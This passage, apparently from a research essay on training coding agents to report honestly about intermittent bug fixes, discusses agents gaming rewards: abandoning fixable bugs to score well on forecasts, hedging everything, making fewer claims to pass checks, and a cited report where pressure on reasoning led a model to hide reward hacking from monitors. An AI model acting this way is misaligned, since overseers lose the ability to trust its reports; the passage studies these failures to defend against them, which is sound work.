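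His hook relied on what the agent reported. A gate for intermittent bugs could instead count runs from the test runner's log, stored where the agent can't edit it, and restart the count whenever the code changes. It could then allow each of the four claims described earlier only when the log contains the required evidence. In the running example, the claim "the test fails less often than before" would require 77 clean runs.

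The gate should always accept "not confirmed", so that an agent working on a very rare bug doesn't get stuck or invent an excuse. It should also count edits and require more clean runs for each new edit. Someone still has to check that the runs happened under conditions where the old code could fail.

A team that uses agents today should start with a gate and required run counts. Neither teaches an agent to judge evidence in situations the rules don't cover, which is the main reason to also develop the hidden-rerun task.

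### How the training could go wrong

Heavy penalties for false claims could teach an agent to hedge on everything. Proper scoring rules discourage this because a vague answer scores worse than an informed one. With the earlier priors, an agent that answered 38%, the average, for every repair would have an expected Brier loss of 0.24, twice that of an agent that ran up to 59 tests and adjusted its answer based on the results. If the grader scores the probability that a reader infers from a written report, adding the same warning to every report won't improve the score.

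An agent rewarded only for the accuracy of its forecast might also abandon bugs that it could fix. It could leave a bug in place, predict a failure and get a nearly perfect score. Damani and colleagues raise this concern about earlier methods that rewarded calibration alone.

Adding one point for a successful repair solves that problem but still gives the agent little reason to attempt hard bugs. If a repair's chance of success is s, its expected reward is s². At a 10% chance, that is 0.01, compared with 0.10 under an ordinary reward for passing tests. If long attempts carry even a small penalty, giving up will have a higher expected reward. Doubling the repair reward to two points raises the expected reward at a 10% chance to 0.11.

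Calibration may also fail to carry over to new tasks. The model with the lowest calibration error on HotpotQA, 0.03, averaged 0.21 on unfamiliar questions. That was still better than the model rewarded only for correctness, but an agent whose confidence is off by 21 percentage points could easily describe a doubtful repair as safe. When the researchers first trained a model on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis, its calibration on new tasks improved, but its accuracy on them fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

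An agent trained on planted races might learn how often its repairs of them succeed instead of learning to weigh test results. To check for this, developers can leave whole categories of bug out of training, such as failures that depend on test order or the clock, and test the agent on those. They can also run the coin-flip experiment described earlier, where the correct probability is known, using failure rates that never appeared in training.

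Finally, training can teach an agent to leave a problem unfixed but stop mentioning it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google looked for reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task properly) in a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If these figures describe the same shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

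In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's conclusion that pressure on the reasoning made the model mention shortcuts less often, but the evidence comes from one small run that wasn't part of any production model.

The same thing could happen with intermittent bugs. If a grader lowers the reward whenever an agent writes "this pass may be luck" or reports a failed run, the agent may learn to omit those statements without changing its repairs. Developers should therefore not penalize the agent's reasoning, and should make sure that admitting a failed run never earns less reward than hiding it. An agent can also pass a transcript check for false claims by making fewer claims. To prevent this, the grader can require every report to give the number of runs,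 failures, excluded runs and attempted edits, and treat a missing number as seriously as a false one.
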